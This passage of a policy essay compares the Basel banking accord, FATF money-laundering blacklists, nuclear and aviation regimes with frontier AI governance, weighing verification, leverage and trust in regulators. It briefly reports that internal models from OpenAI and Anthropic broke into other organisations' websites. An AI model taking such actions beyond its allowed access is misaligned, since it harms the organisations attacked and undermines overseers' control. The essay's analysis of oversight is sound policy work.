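Scholars disagree about why the other governments accepted. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein argued in *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989) that a country that raised its capital requirement alone made its banks safer but less competitive, while a country that left it low risked a collapse. If all the countries raised it together, they could have safer banks without losing business to each other's banks.

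Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that the motive for an international banking rule came from American politics. Politicians had to respond to public anger at American banks without making those banks lose business to foreign competitors. An international rule let them do both by passing some of the cost to foreign banks, especially Japanese ones. In this account, other governments agreed only after the United States used its power in financial markets to remove the option of keeping things as they were.

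The order of events supports Oatley and Nabors. If every country had expected to gain, Washington and London would not have needed to pressure the others. Kapstein's account still explains why regulators cared about each other's capital and why many countries outside the committee later adopted the rule. The two accounts are compatible, since a rule can make everyone safer and still cost one country's banks much more than another's.

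In return, Japan's banks could count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shares towards part of their capital. This concession helped bring Japan into the agreement, and it left the rule weakest where the risk was growing. Those gains were large in 1988, but the Tokyo stock market crashed from 1990 and much of this capital disappeared.

National regulators enforced the accord, and it raised bank capital in several countries. But the Cato Institute notes that critics widely accused it of missing its goals of sounder banks and fairer competition. One flaw was that banks had to hold the same capital against loans to solid and shaky companies. Shaky companies paid more interest, so a bank could earn more by taking greater risks without breaking the rule. A badly designed AI test could similarly let developers take greater risks and still pass.

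The blog post *Redistributive Cooperation, Redux* (2012) argued that a later proposal to raise capital requirements for banks' trading desks involved the same politics. American banks already faced limits on trading with their own money. The new requirements would have made it harder for some European banks to take advantage of those limits.

In the 1980s, American banks wanted a common international rule because Washington already required them to follow a costly domestic one. If Congress passes one of its three AI bills, American developers will have a similar reason to lobby for foreign developers to face the same test. Without a federal law, they can still ask for common standards for convenience, but they lose less if other countries refuse.

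### Blacklists for money laundering

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Its recommendations require banks, for example, to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. A country that doesn't require these checks can attract deposits while other countries suffer the crime, so Simmons expected that such countries would have to be pressured to adopt the rules.

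In 2000 and 2001 the FATF publicly listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, including Russia, Israel and the Philippines. Many of them had no vote on the recommendations. The FATF could not fine them, so most of the penalty came from private foreign banks, which could ask extra questions about every payment or refuse to deal with banks in the listed places. The countries changed their laws, and by October 2006 the FATF had removed them all from the list.

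New laws did not always change what banks and businesses did. In a 2022 review of its own work, the FATF found that 76% of the countries it had assessed met its technical recommendations satisfactorily, up from 36% in 2012. But only 9% were effective at preventing criminals from hiding behind companies.

International standards require firms that set up companies for clients to identify those clients. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman tested compliance for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to such firms in over 180 countries. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and about one in five asked for none at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the laxest.

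The United States had helped to punish other countries for weak controls while its own were poor. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most companies to tell the government who really owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

An AI framework could have the same weakness. A country could pass a testing law, open an office and certify every model local companies submitted. A common body could check for this by copying the email experiment. Its testers could pose as ordinary customers, ask certified models for help with a cyberattack, and publish how often each country's models gave it. This would be cheaper than most inspections, and governments could not prepare for it.

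### Whether AI meets the conditions

The same four conditions helped these common rules to work, though none of the cases met them all perfectly.

| Condition | Nuclear energy | Aviation | Banking | Money laundering | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can verify conduct | Yes, at declared sites | Yes | Partly, through bank accounts | Laws easily, practice poorly | Partly |
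| The leader can withhold something valuable | Reactors and fuel | Air routes | Business in New York and London | Links with foreign banks | Yes, for chips and the newest models |
| Others trust the regulator | The IAEA, from the 1960s | The FAA, until 2019 | Mostly | Partly | No |
| There are few rival suppliers | Yes, once the Soviet Union cooperated | Yes | Few comparable financial centres | Few comparable financial centres | Yes for chips, no for models |

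AI only partly meets the condition that outsiders can verify conduct. They can test any open-weight model, and any closed model that a developer gives them access to, but they cannot reliably detect a model that a company trains in secret or uses only for its own research. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that internal models had broken into other organisations' websites, the public had to rely largely on the companies' accounts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who doubt that formal verification is possible look instead to transparency, shared norms and contact between experts. These measures could reduce mistrust, but they would not catch someone determined to cheat.

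Washington has leverage because it can withhold the newest American models, which allied governments wanted enough to request in June. This leverage fades faster than the leverage reactor suppliers had over India in 1960, because a hospital that loses an American model can download a Chinese one that is about three months behind. Advanced chips give Washington longer-lasting leverage, because a country needs years to build factories that can make them.

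No American AI regulator has the trust that the FAA had before 2019. CAISI's recent lack of a head and the secrecy around federal testing have made that trust harder to build. Other countries have more reason to trust Britain's AI Security Institute, though it cannot legally force an American company to hand over a model. The FAA earned its reputation over decades, so even a well-designed American testing body would probably need to publish accurate results for years to earn similar trust.

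American, Dutch and Taiwanese companies control the main steps in making advanced chips, so their governments could agree on conditions for selling them. No similar group could control AI models without China, which is a rival supplier.

China might cooperate if it felt threatened by the spread of AI, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. The Soviet Union called nuclear safeguards a trap until it began to worry about West Germany and about China, whose nuclear program it had helped. China has so far gained goodwill from sharing its AI models. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model against Chinese banks or hospitals, China's leaders might want limits on what anyone can publish, including Chinese companies. The United States would then have a partner for a narrow rule on the most dangerous open models, but it would have to negotiate that rule with China, as it negotiated nuclear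 export rules with the Soviet Union.
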